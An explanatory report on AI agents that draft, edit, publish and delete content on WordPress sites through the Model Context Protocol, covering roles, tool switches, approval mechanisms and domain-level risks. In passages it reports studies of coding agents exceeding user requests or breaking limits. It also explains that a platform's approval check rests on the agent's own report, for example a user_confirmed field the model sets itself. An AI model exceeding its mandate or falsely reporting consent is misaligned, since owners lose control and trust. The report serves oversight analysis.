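# AI agents that write, edit and publish website content under human approval: risks and safeguards

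## Publishing platforms and the agents that now use them

A content management system (CMS) is software that stores a website's pages and posts and lets people edit and publish them. To announce new opening hours, a bakery owner signs in, types into an editor and presses a button, and the CMS builds the page that visitors see. WordPress, the most widely used CMS, is open-source software that anyone can install on a server. WordPress.com, which Automattic hosts for people who don't want to manage a server, also runs on it.

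Since March 2026, WordPress.com has let AI agents draft, edit, publish and delete content on its customers' sites. Automattic says the owner stays in control the whole time. How much control the owner actually has depends a good deal on the states a post can be in and the roles of the people who work on it, both of which were features of WordPress long before AI agents used it.

### Post states and roles

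*Post Status*, a page of the official WordPress documentation, lists eight built-in states, and five of them cover the ordinary life of a post. A draft is a saved post or page that visitors cannot see. A pending post is one that its writer has submitted for review and that waits for somebody with the right to publish it. A scheduled post, which WordPress labels "future", goes live on a date that somebody has set. A published post is open to everyone, including people who have not signed in. A trashed post has left the site, but WordPress still holds the text. (The other three are private posts, automatic saves, and a technical state for items such as attachments that take their status from a parent post.)

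All of these posts sit in the same database table, and a single field tells them apart. When a writer presses "Publish", WordPress changes that field to "publish", and that change alone makes the post public. A person may hesitate for a week before pressing the button, but a program with the right access can change the field as easily as it can correct a typo.

Who has the right access is a matter of roles. A role is a level of access to a site that fixes what an account may do, and *Roles and Capabilities*, also from the WordPress documentation, defines each one as a bundle of named capabilities, such as the capability to publish posts or to moderate comments. Four roles do most of the work on a typical site:

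| Role | Write own drafts | Publish own posts | Edit other people's posts | Moderate comments, manage categories | Change site settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Author | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Editor | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Administrator | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Below these stands the Subscriber, who can manage only a profile, and above them the Super Admin, who runs a network of several sites.

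The roles in the table follow the newsroom division between people who write and people who publish. A Contributor who finishes an article sees a "Submit for Review" button where an Author would see "Publish". Pressing it marks the post as pending, and an Editor then reads it and decides whether to publish it. The Contributor cannot change the post once it is live, because editing published posts is a separate capability that Contributors lack.

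On small sites, the same person often writes, reviews and publishes. WordPress creates an Administrator account at installation, which may be the only account on a one-person site. An agent that connects through that account gets an Administrator's permissions. An owner who wants the agent to write and a human to publish has to set that up, for instance by connecting the agent through a second account with the Contributor role. The risk is slightly greater on a stand-alone WordPress site, where Administrators and Editors can also put JavaScript (code that runs in the visitor's browser) into a post. The WordPress documentation warns against giving untrusted users that capability.

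### What makes an agent different from a writing assistant

Before AI agents could use publishing platforms, many people already used AI to write for their websites, but a person had to put the text on the site. They would ask a chatbot for a post, copy the answer into the editor, perhaps change a few lines, and publish it.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, rather than only producing text. *Your AI agent can now create, edit, and manage content on WordPress.com*, Allen's repost of WordPress.com's launch announcement, includes a sample request that asks the agent to approve every pending comment on the latest post and answer the one about pricing. To carry out this one-sentence request, the agent has to find the latest post, fetch the comments awaiting moderation, approve them, identify the one about pricing, get the price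 from somewhere, and write and post a reply.

Using an agent adds places where a mistake can occur. When a person pastes in text, an error is usually in words that were just on their screen. An agent can also choose the wrong post, answer the wrong comment, or put a good paragraph on a live page when the owner wanted a draft.

Connecting an agent to a WordPress site takes little effort. In *WordPress MCP*, web developer Coyier (2026) describes turning on one switch in a hosting company's dashboard and then signing in with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Coyier could then tell the agent to create a draft post. Coyier guessed that the connection worked because the site also ran Jetpack, a plugin that links a WordPress site to WordPress.com, but was not sure. If an experienced developer is unsure how the agent gets access, many site owners will not know either.

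### How WordPress.com opened to agents

WordPress.com gave AI agents access in stages over about five months. In October 2025 it adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools offered by other services. At that point, agents could look up a site's content, traffic figures and settings but not change them, according to AlternativeTo's *WordPress.com integrates MCP, enabling AI assistants to access site data securely* (2025). Only sites on paid plans qualified, and their owners had to turn the feature on.

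On 22 January 2026, the company added sign-in through OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without giving it the password. *Connect AI Agents to WordPress.com with OAuth 2.1 and MCP*, posted by Allen, repeats the company's description of the steps. The AI application requests access, and the person's browser opens a WordPress.com page where the person approves the connection. WordPress.com then issues tokens, which are digital keys that the application uses from then on and renews automatically. The owner can revoke access at any time in the site's MCP settings. Approving the connection as a whole is different from agreeing to a particular edit, which might come up weeks later.

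An official connector for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, became available in February and let users pick WordPress.com from a list in their Claude settings. 365 Community's *It's official*, a repost of the company's instructions, explained that this connector was also read-only, so Claude could not create, update or delete anything. Setup took more steps for ChatGPT users. In March, they still needed a paid subscription, had to switch on a developer mode, and had to enter the address of the WordPress.com server by hand (PPC Land, 2026).

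WordPress.com gave AI agents write access on 20 March 2026, with 19 operations covering posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media. Agents could create and edit posts and pages, publish drafts, and turn published posts back into drafts. They could also approve, reply to, delete and mark comments as spam, create and reorganise categories and tags, and correct image captions and descriptions. Before writing a page, they could look up the site's colours, fonts and ready-made layouts so that the new page would match the existing ones. WordPress.com presented the change as a response to its users, thousands of whom had connected an AI tool while access was read-only and then asked for one that could make changes.

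When WordPress.com launched write access for agents in March, owners had to turn on each write operation separately, and the company promised that the agent would ask before every change. It has since added operations, some of them for domain names, and in November 2026 it opened agent access to every plan, including the free one (Peduzzi, 2026, *Free WordPress MCP on WordPress.com for ChatGPT and Claude*). Owners can now choose whether the agent asks each time or "goes ahead on its own", according to the connector's page in Claude's directory (Anthropic, *WordPress*).

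### How many sites this concerns

WordPress.com users publish about 70 million new posts a month, by the company's count. That figure includes all posts on the service, whether people or software wrote them.

WordPress runs more than 43% of all websites and holds 60.5% of the market for content management systems, according to figures that Automattic presented in December 2025 and The Next Web repeated in *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026). Tiwari's *WordPress Statistics for 2026* puts the share of all websites at 42.5% in April 2026, down from a peak of 43.6% in 2024. Both estimates of that share count every site that runs the WordPress software. WordPress.com hosts only some of those sites, so the estimates overstate how much of the web the March launch opened to agents.

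However, agents are gaining other ways to connect to the rest of those sites. In February, *From Abilities to AI Agents* (WordPress Developer Blog, 2026) introduced the MCP Adapter, which connects agents to the WordPress software itself, wherever it runs. The adapter builds on a WordPress 6.9 feature that lets developers register a site's functions in a standard form so that other programs can discover and run them. The Next Web noted in March that the adapter was still being added to the core software. Sites that run the Jetpack plugin can also use the Claude connector. The 43% is best read as an upper limit that the real figure may approach over time.

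### Why owners want an agent on their site

AI agents appeal to website owners mostly because they can do dull work. *Four Website Chores Your AI Agent Can Help With* (Peduzzi, 2026) begins with jobs that are easy to put off: changing a name on every page where it appears, checking images for missing alt text, and reading through the comments to find the one question that needs a reply. None of these is difficult, but they pile up because each takes time from the work the owner set up the site to do.

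The strongest case for using agents is writing alt text, the short image descriptions that screen readers speak aloud to blind visitors and that search engines also use. Accessibility standards require alt text, but large sites often lack much of it because someone has had to open each image in the dashboard and type a description. PPC Land estimates that this takes hours for a library of several hundred files, which is plausible, though nobody timed it. An agent can list every image without a description and propose one for each.

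The proposed alt text may be wrong. WordPress.com's own sample request tells the agent to base its suggestions on "the filename or attachment context". If a file is named "IMG_2041.jpg" rather than "rye-loaf-sliced.jpg", an agent that can't look at the picture has to guess from the surrounding page. A wrong guess would be hard to catch, since most sighted visitors never see alt text.

Out-of-date details are a similar case. When a business moves or a member of staff leaves, the old address or name may remain on a dozen pages, and a person searching by hand will probably miss one. Owners can also ask the agent to trash every draft older than a certain age, which clears out neglected drafts but may also remove a half-finished essay that someone meant to come back to.

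Staying in charge of an agent takes up some of the time it is meant to save. PPC Land notes that an agent can work through a backlog of comments in one session, provided that the user confirms each action. A hundred comments could then require a hundred confirmations, and an owner who turned to the agent to save time has a strong incentive to go through them quickly.

Other platforms besides WordPress.com also let AI agents work on websites. Webflow, a hosted website builder, documents tools that let an agent create and manage items in a site's CMS and publish single pages or the whole site. Webflow tells developers that agents work within the roles a team has already assigned. Agents can also work on a separate branch of a page, which Webflow recommends for trying changes without affecting the live site. The hosting company SiteGround offers its own agent for WordPress, which does more than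 manage content. It can change a site's settings, reset passwords, and add a new editor to every connected site with a single request. It can also change users' roles, and with them the limits meant to restrict what people and other agents can do. SiteGround's setting for high-impact actions, "Power Mode", is off by default.

### The safeguards announced at launch

Automattic built its March announcement around the owner's control of the agent, and The Next Web called trust the practical question for users. The company promised five safeguards:

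- Permissions: the agent can do only what the role of the connected account allows, and only through the operations that the owner has switched on.
- Approval: before it creates, updates or deletes anything, the agent describes the change and asks the person to confirm it.
- Drafts: new posts and pages start as drafts, and the agent warns the person when an edit to a published post will be visible at once.
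- Trash: deleted posts, pages, comments and media stay recoverable for 30 days, whereas categories and tags vanish for good after an extra warning.
- Log: the site's activity log shows the changes that the agent has made, and the owner can read it in the dashboard.

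## How an agent reads and changes a site through a tool protocol

An agent changes a WordPress.com site by exchanging structured messages with the platform instead of using the dashboard. The messages follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A service that follows this standard describes its operations in a common form, so any AI application that also follows it can use them without custom code. In July 2026, the standard's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with it.

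### Client, server and model

In MCP, the client is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude or ChatGPT. The server is the service that offers tools, in this case WordPress.com. The language model works on the client's side and never contacts the server directly. It can only write a tool call, which is a structured request to perform one operation, for the client to send.

The order of events is the same for any task:

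1. The person connects the client to the server and signs in.
2. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
3. The client passes the list to the model along with the person's request.
4. The model picks a tool and writes a tool call.
5. The client sends the call to the server.
6. The server checks the call, carries it out or refuses it, and returns a result.
7. The client hands the result to the model, which either answers the person or writes another call.

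Before sending each call, the client can stop and ask the person to approve it, but its developers decide whether it does. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call. Standards documents use "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations. Under this specification, servers MUST control access and check every input, while clients SHOULD ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and SHOULD show the person what they are about to send.

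An AI application can therefore comply with the standard without ever asking its user anything, but a server must restrict what accounts can do. The earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2025), made the same distinction and was in force when WordPress.com launched its write tools in March 2026.

### What signing in settles

In January, WordPress.com added a browser sign-in that gives the client tokens instead of a password. WordPress.com treats any request that carries one of these tokens as a request from the account of the person who approved the connection.

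WordPress.com's developer guide, *MCP on WordPress.com*, last updated in May 2026, lists some protections for this exchange. One of them, PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), protects the short code that passes through the browser during sign-in. The client creates a secret when sign-in begins and must present it to exchange the code for a token, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it to get one. The user can disconnect an agent on the "Connected Apps" page in their account's security settings.

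Some clients require an extra step. According to PPC Land's *WordPress.com write capabilities let AI agents edit your live site*, ChatGPT users had to select the WordPress.com connector in each new chat before ChatGPT could reach the site. This is a small nuisance, but it prevents unrelated chats from accessing the site.

### What the model reads about each tool

Once connected, the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns an entry for every tool. Each entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which formally specifies the fields a call may contain, their types, and which are required. The model relies on the description to decide when to use the tool and on the schema to fill in the call.

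Because the model reads the tool descriptions, a company can use them to give it instructions. Scalekit, which supplies connectors for agents, reproduced WordPress.com's tool descriptions around September 2026. In the description for creating a new site, which is several hundred words long, WordPress.com tells the model to ask one question, about the site's title, and not to ask about audience, tone or goals. Once the site exists, the model is supposed to share the address and stop.

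A tool's entry may also carry annotations, which are short labels describing its behaviour. MCP has four that bear on risk:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | no |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something? | yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | no |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside systems? | yes |

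A client might run a read-only tool without asking but show a warning before running a destructive one. A client that follows the protocol's defaults treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous. The server's developers write the labels, called annotations, and the protocol doesn't ensure that they are accurate. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

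This rule led Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, to ask how a client could use an annotation that it can't trust, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The developers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The post advises client developers to keep their "actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls", which work the same way every time, whatever the model does.

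False labels are little risk for a site owner who connects to WordPress.com's official server. The bigger problem is that a label applies to a whole tool, and in March 2026 WordPress.com put all its write operations into one tool. Any label on that tool would have applied equally to creating a draft and to permanently deleting a category. A client would have had to inspect the contents of each call to treat the two differently.

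### Drafting a post about new opening hours

Suppose the bakery owner asks an agent to "draft a post about our new opening hours". The steps below follow the schema in *WordPress.com MCP tools reference* as of March 2026.

The client already has the tool list, which includes `wpcom-mcp-content-authoring`. This tool accepts three actions: "list", "describe" and "execute". The model starts with "list", and WordPress.com returns the names of the available operations, such as `posts.create` and `tags.delete`. The model then calls the tool with "describe" and `posts.create`, and receives the fields that a new post can have. Nothing on the site has changed so far. WordPress.com probably splits the process into stages to save space, since the model would otherwise have to read the fields of every operation before each task.

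Next, the agent is meant to tell the owner what it plans to do and wait for an answer. If the owner agrees, the model writes the call that creates the post. With the technical details of the connection left out, it would look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "wpcom-mcp-content-authoring",
    "arguments": {
      "wpcom_site": "ourbakery.example",
      "action": "execute",
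      "operation": "posts.create",
      "params": {
        "title": { "raw": "New opening hours" },
        "content": { "raw": "From Monday we open at 7 a.m." },
        "status": "draft",
        "user_confirmed": true
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The last field is the agent's own report that the owner agreed. The status field defaults to "draft" if the model leaves it out, but it also accepts "publish", "future", "pending" and "private". If the model wrote "publish", the same call would make the post visible to visitors, provided the account had permission to publish.

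WordPress.com carries out the operation and replies with a description of the new post. A shortened version would be:

```json
{
  "id": 482,
  "type": "post",
  "status": "draft",
  "link": "https://ourbakery.example/?p=482",
  "title": { "rendered": "New opening hours" }
}
```

The reply may also contain a field named `_content_warnings`, which lists any formatting or code that WordPress removed while saving. The saved post can therefore differ from the text the agent sent, and WordPress.com tells the agent to check this field after every save. The client passes the reply to the model, and the owner gets a message from the model that the draft is ready.

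If the call contains a mistake, such as a date in the wrong format, the server returns an error that explains the problem. The specification recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. This lets agents complete long tasks without help, but it also means the owner may never hear about the failed attempts.

If the bakery already has a page with its hours, the agent would update it by calling `pages.update` with the page's number, and WordPress.com would change only the fields included in the call. If the page is published, visitors see the change immediately. The call identifies the page only by its number, so an agent that has mixed up two pages can send a valid call that overwrites the wrong one.

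WordPress.com has revised these tools since March. By about September 2026, the content tool still had the same three actions but had gained operations for editing a single section of a page. In its description, the company directs the model to use these for small changes and to keep `pages.update` for new content and full rewrites. This limits the damage from a careless edit, because an agent changing one line of opening hours no longer has to resend the rest of the page.

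In December 2026, Anthropic's connector page for WordPress listed separate tools under yet another set of names, including `wpcom-content-items-create`, `wpcom-content-items-update` and `wpcom-content-items-delete`. With separate tools, a client can tell creating from deleting by the name alone and set a different rule for each. A rule that blocks `posts.delete` has no effect on a tool with a different name, so anyone writing instructions or filters for an agent needs to check which set of tools it receives.

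### Permissions and instructions

The platform enforces permissions, which are limits set in advance on what the agent's account can do. If a Contributor's agent tries to publish a post, WordPress.com blocks the attempt, regardless of how the agent words the request or what it infers the owner wants.

Many of the rules in WordPress.com's tool descriptions are of another kind. They tell the model how to behave, and they work only if the model follows them. The two kinds can sit side by side in the same description, in the same firm tone:

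| Rule | Who applies it | If the model disregards the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors can't publish | platform | The call fails |
| Only accounts that can manage a site's settings may change its domain records | platform | The call fails |
| Invitations can offer only the five standard roles | platform | The call fails |
| Show the owner a post's title before asking to delete it | model | The owner approves without seeing the title |
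| Never send an invitation just to test the tool | model | A real person gets an email |
| Ask the owner for missing details and don't invent them | model | The call goes out with invented details |

The platform enforces some rules by default but lets the model decide whether to override them. For example, WordPress.com refuses when an agent tries to change the records of a domain that another company's servers manage, because the change would have no effect. The agent can override the refusal by setting `apply_without_wpcom_nameservers` to true, but the description allows this only after the agent has explained the consequences to the user.

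Instructions of this kind are still useful. A permission can stop an agent from inviting anyone, but it can't easily make the agent ask for the right email address first. Current models follow such instructions most of the time, and adding a sentence to a description takes little effort. However, a model can misread an instruction, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a conflicting one from another source. An owner who would be badly hurt by a particular action should look for a permission that blocks it.

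### Roles and switches

WordPress.com gives the agent the role of the person who signed in. According to its support guide, *Enable MCP tool access for AI agents*, in May 2026 an Administrator's agent could use every tool, while an Editor's could manage content and comments but not site settings or plugins. Authors' and Contributors' agents could do less.

In addition to the role, WordPress.com offers switches for individual operations. The person turns on MCP access in their account settings and then sees separate lists of read and write tools, grouped into categories such as posts, pages and design. As of May, turning on access enabled all the read tools and none of the write tools. The launch press release, *Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor, and Other AI Agents Can Now Take Direct Action* (2026), had promised that nothing would be enabled by default. That was true of MCP access as a whole, but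 turning it on let the agent read posts, traffic figures and settings without any further choice by the owner.

The owner can turn on operations one at a time from a list, or use an "Enable all" switch for a category. A bakery that wants help with drafts could turn on post creation and leave deletion off. The agent could not then delete a post through MCP, even if it were signed in as an Administrator.

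The account settings apply to all of a person's sites, which creates a problem for sites with several contributors. If an Editor turns on write access in their own account, it also applies to the bakery's site, even if the bakery's owner doesn't know about MCP. Site administrators can prevent this by turning tools off in the site's own settings, if they know those settings exist. The site settings override the account settings, so a tool that is off for the site is off for everyone who works on it.

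Changes to the tool switches may not reach the agent straight away. WordPress.com advises restarting the connection after disabling tools so that the client fetches a new tool list.

### A separate account for the agent

Least privilege is the security practice of giving an account only the access its job requires. On WordPress.com, the simplest way to apply it is to sign the agent in through a second account with the Contributor role, so a person still has to publish each draft.

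The Contributor role works well for the opening-hours post, but not for most of the chores owners want to hand over. A Contributor can't change a published page, approve a comment or reorganise categories. An agent that replaces an old address across a dozen live pages needs the Editor role, which also lets it rewrite or delete all the other content on the site. No standard WordPress role lets an account submit changes to published pages for review.

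An owner can narrow the gap by giving the agent an account with the Editor role and switching off deletion and the publishing of new posts, as far as the available switches allow. The agent can still do the upkeep. This setup takes some planning, and someone who runs a site alone may well decide it isn't worth the trouble and connect the agent through the Administrator account.

### WordPress VIP's stricter defaults

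Automattic also runs WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large organisations, and there it starts from tighter limits. When WordPress VIP (2026) announced its own MCP server in July, it said that agents could not write to production, meaning the live site that visitors see, until an organisation's administrator allowed it for that application. (WordPress VIP calls each customer site an application.)

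According to WordPress VIP's *Activate and configure Secure MCP* (2026), before an agent can reach anything, an administrator must activate MCP for the whole organisation and then turn on each set of tools for a particular application. One set works on the website's content, and the other on its hosting, including backups, domains and new versions of the site's code. Live and test copies of a site have separate switches, so a team can test an agent on a copy before giving it access to the live site.

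WordPress VIP also hides tools from agents whose users aren't allowed to use them. This keeps an agent from wasting time on calls that would fail and from offering its user something it can't do. MCP lets a server return a different tool list depending on the authorisation sent with the request. The server still has to refuse unauthorised calls, because someone could guess a hidden tool's name.

WordPress VIP limits what agents can do partly through permissions and partly through instructions. Its *WordPress MCP tools* (2026) describes an operation for changing site settings that accepts only settings on an approved list and skips all others, giving a reason. Agents can move a post to the trash but cannot delete it permanently. The same page also tells agents never to publish a homepage "without explicit instruction", a rule that, like those on WordPress.com, relies on the model to follow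 it.

Cutting off a single agent quickly can be difficult. According to WordPress VIP's *Connect an MCP client to Secure MCP*, an access token lasts 14 days and the token that renews it lasts 30. To revoke access immediately, an administrator has to contact support or turn off MCP for the entire organisation, which also stops every other team's agents.

### From posts to domain records

In March 2026, an agent on WordPress.com could change posts, pages, comments, media details, categories and tags. By about September, it could change nearly everything an owner can change in the dashboard. Scalekit reproduced descriptions of 19 tools, some of which contain many operations.

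| Area | What an agent could do by September 2026 | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins | Install, activate, deactivate, update and uninstall them | A shop or booking form stops working, or its data disappears |
| Collaborators | Invite people, change roles, remove access | A stranger gains control of the site, or a colleague loses access |
| Site structure | Edit templates, menus and site-wide styles | An error appears on every page at once |
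| Settings and themes | Change settings, activate another theme | The whole site looks or behaves differently |
| Domain records | Edit records, change nameservers, set up email | The website or the company's email goes offline |
| New sites | Create a site on the user's account | An unwanted site exists |

Several of the newer operations can do much wider damage than a wrong post, which is embarrassing but leaves the rest of the site working. Templates supply the parts that pages share, such as the header and footer, so one bad edit to a footer can put the wrong telephone number on every page. WordPress.com warns the model in the template tool's description that changes affect all visitors.

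Domain records carry the most serious risk for many businesses. They are part of the domain name system (DNS), the internet directory that browsers use to find websites and mail servers use to deliver email. An agent that replaces the wrong record can make the bakery's website unreachable, even though its pages are intact. If the agent removes a mail record, emailed orders may stop arriving, and the owner might not notice for days. Corrections can take hours to reach everyone because other computers temporarily keep copies of old records.

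WordPress.com provides a tool that restores its default records for a website's address. That would bring the bakery's pages back if the domain uses WordPress.com's nameservers, the servers that hold the domain's records. The tool doesn't restore lost mail records, so the owner would need to know what those were to restore them.

A mistake with collaborators' roles poses a different danger because it gives someone else the power to make changes. The September descriptions require a preview and confirmation before an agent changes a person's role or removes their access. They don't require a preview for inviting a new person, even though an invitation can offer the Administrator role. The model has to get the address and role from the owner rather than invent them, but this is one of the rules that only the model applies. If an agent mistypes the address when inviting a new Administrator,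 the invitation offers full control of the site to whoever reads that inbox.

A platform can reserve a step for the person, such as completing a purchase, without relying on the model to enforce it. An agent can search for a domain name, prepare the order and produce a checkout link, but the person has to open the link to complete the purchase. A confused agent could therefore suggest a useless domain, but it couldn't spend the owner's money on it.

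When WordPress.com adds a tool to its server, the client finds it the next time it requests the list of tools, without anyone installing an update. Anthropic warns on its connector page that it doesn't control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that those tools won't change. An agent that an owner connected in March to help with blog posts could therefore be able to manage domains by September.

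If WordPress.com leaves each new write operation off until the owner turns it on, as its May documentation describes for write tools in general, the agent can't gain new write abilities without the owner's knowledge. The tool for creating sites appears to work this way. When the owner hasn't enabled it, WordPress.com returns a link to the relevant setting, and the agent is supposed to send the owner there before doing anything else. Checking the list of write tools every few months would still be sensible, especially for people who used "Enable all".

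### Routes for self-hosted sites

Most WordPress sites run on servers that Automattic doesn't control, and their owners have to choose how an agent connects. *WordPress MCP: 4 Ways to Connect an AI Agent* (Dubey, 2026) compares the official MCP Adapter, a server for the page-building plugin Elementor, unofficial servers, and direct use of the Abilities API. Sites with the Jetpack plugin can also use WordPress.com's connector.

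Several of these are built on the Abilities API, a WordPress 6.9 feature for registering a site's functions. webhosting.today's *WordPress.com gives AI agents write access to your site* (2026) explains that the definition of each registered function, or "ability", covers what information the function takes, what it returns, and how WordPress should check that the user is allowed to run it. For example, a booking plugin could register an ability to cancel a reservation and limit it to staff accounts.

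The MCP Adapter turns abilities into MCP tools that an agent can find and call. According to the WordPress Developer Blog, WordPress comes with only three abilities, which return information about the site, the current user and the server's software. On a site with no other abilities, an agent using the adapter can't even write a draft. Plugin developers have to add further abilities and mark each one as available to agents. By October 2026 the adapter had more than 50,000 installations, though it was still experimental (Blanco, 2026, *WordPress MCP: agentes de IA editando tu sitio*).

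This arrangement puts the permission check next to the function it protects, so the same check applies whether the request comes from an agent or from another program. Its weakness is that each plugin's developer writes the check. If the developer of the booking plugin forgets to limit cancellations to staff, the adapter will pass the mistake on to every agent that connects.

A useful agent needs more than three abilities. Third-party plugins add others, and they vary a great deal in how they handle access. *Agent Abilities for MCP* (Amir, 2026) adds 153 abilities, all off until the owner turns them on. The owner picks a WordPress user for the agent to act as, and the plugin rechecks that user's rights before every call. This is close to the separate low-privilege account described above, with the setup built in. The plugin directory showed only ten active installations in August 2026, so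 hardly anyone outside the project has had a chance to find the plugin's faults.

To connect Workato's *WordPress Content Operations MCP server* to a self-hosted site, the owner supplies a username and an application password, which is a separate password that WordPress creates for use by a program. Workato requires the account to have at least the Editor role, so the owner can't connect the agent through a Contributor account, even if they only want it to write drafts.

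| Route | What an agent can do at first | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress.com connector, through Jetpack | Use the tools that are switched on | The user's role and WordPress.com's switches |
| MCP Adapter alone | Read basic information | The checks written into each ability |
| Agent Abilities for MCP | Nothing | The chosen user's role and the plugin's switches |
| Workato | Manage content | The role of the account, which must be Editor or higher |

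For an owner who mainly wants drafts, the third-party plugin has the best defaults in theory. The official adapter has far more users, but it can't create a draft until a developer adds an ability for it. Either choice adds software that can contain security flaws. Before connecting an agent by any of these routes, the owner should find out which user the agent will act as and test that user's limits, for instance by asking the agent to publish a harmless post that those limits should block.

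## How a platform knows that a person approved

Permissions limit what an agent can do on a site. Within those limits, an owner may still want to decide case by case. The bakery owner might let an agent delete pages, because old seasonal menus pile up, but want to agree to each deletion first. Approval is a person's agreement to one specific action before the agent takes it.

WordPress.com promised "explicit user confirmation at every step" in its March 2026 press release, *Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor, and Other AI Agents Can Now Take Direct Action*. However, the site owner and the agent talk inside an AI application that another company usually runs, and WordPress.com receives only the agent's tool calls. To know whether someone approved a change, a platform has to rely on the agent's report, leave the question to the AI application, or ask the person directly.

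### What counts as approval

Companies use the word "approve" loosely. Automattic tells users of its MCP products that they "explicitly approve what data and actions each AI agent can access", but this is a permission, which the owner grants in advance for a whole class of actions. For example, an owner who turned on page deletion in March has not agreed to the deletion of the Easter menu in May.

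An earlier instruction is not approval either, though the distinction is less clear. If the owner tells the agent to delete last year's Easter menu, asking again mainly checks that the agent has found the right page. But "Keep the menu pages up to date" could cover deletions and rewrites that the owner never pictured. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people rarely word their requests precisely enough to settle such questions. They think a better model would not close every gap, because some of the missing information exists only in the user's head. They cite an experiment on vaguely specified software tasks in which letting agents ask questions improved success by up to 74%.

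Stored instructions can also be mistaken for approval, even months later. MainWP, which makes software for managing many WordPress sites, lets an AI consult saved records about each site but rules that "no record authorizes a change to a site". For example, the AI could use a January note that a client likes short headlines to guide a rewrite in June, but a person would still have to approve the rewrite.

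Reviewing a change afterwards is useful too, since the owner can quickly fix mistakes such as typos, but it comes too late for some actions. If the agent invites the wrong person to the site, the owner can cancel the invitation but can't take back the email.

Wang and colleagues use the term "runtime approval" for approval in the strict sense, where the user accepts or rejects individual operations while the agent works. They found it in 15 of the 21 widely used agent systems whose public documentation they examined up to April 2026. They counted setting boundaries in advance separately and found it in 16. The systems were mostly tools for programming, operating computers and business work, and the figures don't cover how a publishing platform would learn whether a user had approved an operation.

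### When the agent reports the approval

WordPress.com mainly relies on agent-reported approval, in which the agent's report is the platform's only evidence that a person approved. The tool descriptions that Scalekit reproduced in September 2026 require the model to describe exactly what it plans to do, ask the user, and wait for a reply before creating, updating or deleting any content. After the reply, the model calls the tool again with `user_confirmed` set to true.

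WordPress.com requires the field for these operations, so a call without it should fail. But the model fills in the field itself, just as it fills in the post's title. An agent whose owner read and approved the draft can send the same call as an agent that asked nobody, so the field alone doesn't show the server that anyone was asked.

The descriptions also treat operations of similar weight quite differently:

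| Operation | Must the model ask first? | Does the description mention `user_confirmed`? | Does WordPress.com offer a preview first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, pages, comments, categories | yes | yes | no |
| Templates, menus, site-wide styles | yes | yes | no |
| Installing or updating a plugin | yes | yes | no |
| Uninstalling a plugin | yes | yes | yes |
| Changing a collaborator's role, removing access | yes | yes | yes |
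| Site settings, choice of theme | yes | no | no |
| Account profile, notifications | yes | no | no |
| Inviting a collaborator | no, but the owner must have requested it | no | no |
| Domain records, nameservers | no | no | no |

Adding a tag, which hardly anyone will notice, requires the field, but the description for changing the whole site's theme doesn't mention it. WordPress.com may still include it in the detailed schema that the model fetches before a call. The missing field is a smaller concern, because it wouldn't prove that the owner approved the change. The tools in the last row are more worrying, because their descriptions contain no general instruction to ask first and a wrong domain record can do a lot of damage.

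Previews are better than a yes alone because the owner can decide using information from the platform instead of the model's guess about what would be lost. When an agent tries to uninstall a plugin without setting `user_confirmed`, WordPress.com returns a preview that takes the plugin's data into account, and the agent is supposed to use it to confirm with the owner before calling again. This works only if the agent passes the preview on. The description also doesn't make clear whether an agent could skip the preview by setting the field on its first call.

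MemberPress, a WordPress plugin for selling memberships, closes that second gap. It has six destructive tools, and each needs two calls. The first call returns a preview and a single-use token, and the second must include the token. Actions that only undo something, such as resuming a subscription, skip this check. MemberPress checks the token on the server, so an agent can't avoid the first call by wording its request differently. But the token goes to the agent, which can send it back without asking anyone. The check ensures that the agent receives a preview, but it still relies on the agent to show that preview to a person.

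Wang and colleagues call rules that a model has to apply to itself "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". That criticism is fair when someone is trying to manipulate the agent, but it understates what such rules do in ordinary use.

Agent-reported approval works with any client that can call a tool, even if its developers never built a confirmation prompt, because the agent asks for approval in the conversation. It also adds little friction, and the owner can answer "yes, but keep the photo", which a pair of buttons doesn't allow. It catches many ordinary misunderstandings too. If the agent says it is about to update "Opening hours 2019", the owner will probably notice that it has picked the wrong page.

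Some evidence suggests that telling a model to ask for consent makes it much less likely to exceed a request. The Romanian technology site Playtech, in *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, reports on the study *Overeager Coding Agents*, which covered about 7,500 runs of four coding products. In the comparison runs, Claude Code never went beyond the request when a sentence about getting the user's consent was in place, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. The study tested coding agents, so the results may not carry over to website agents. Changing the model within a single product also moved the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points.

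*Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a second study that Playtech describes, tested three coding agents on 2,208 vague requests, and the agents broke at least one limit in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Warnings about the consequences of an action did little to hold the agents back when the target was unclear. WordPress.com's tool descriptions tell the model to ask and also warn it, for example, that template edits affect every visitor. If the results of both studies carry over to websites, the instruction to ask is much more useful than the warning.

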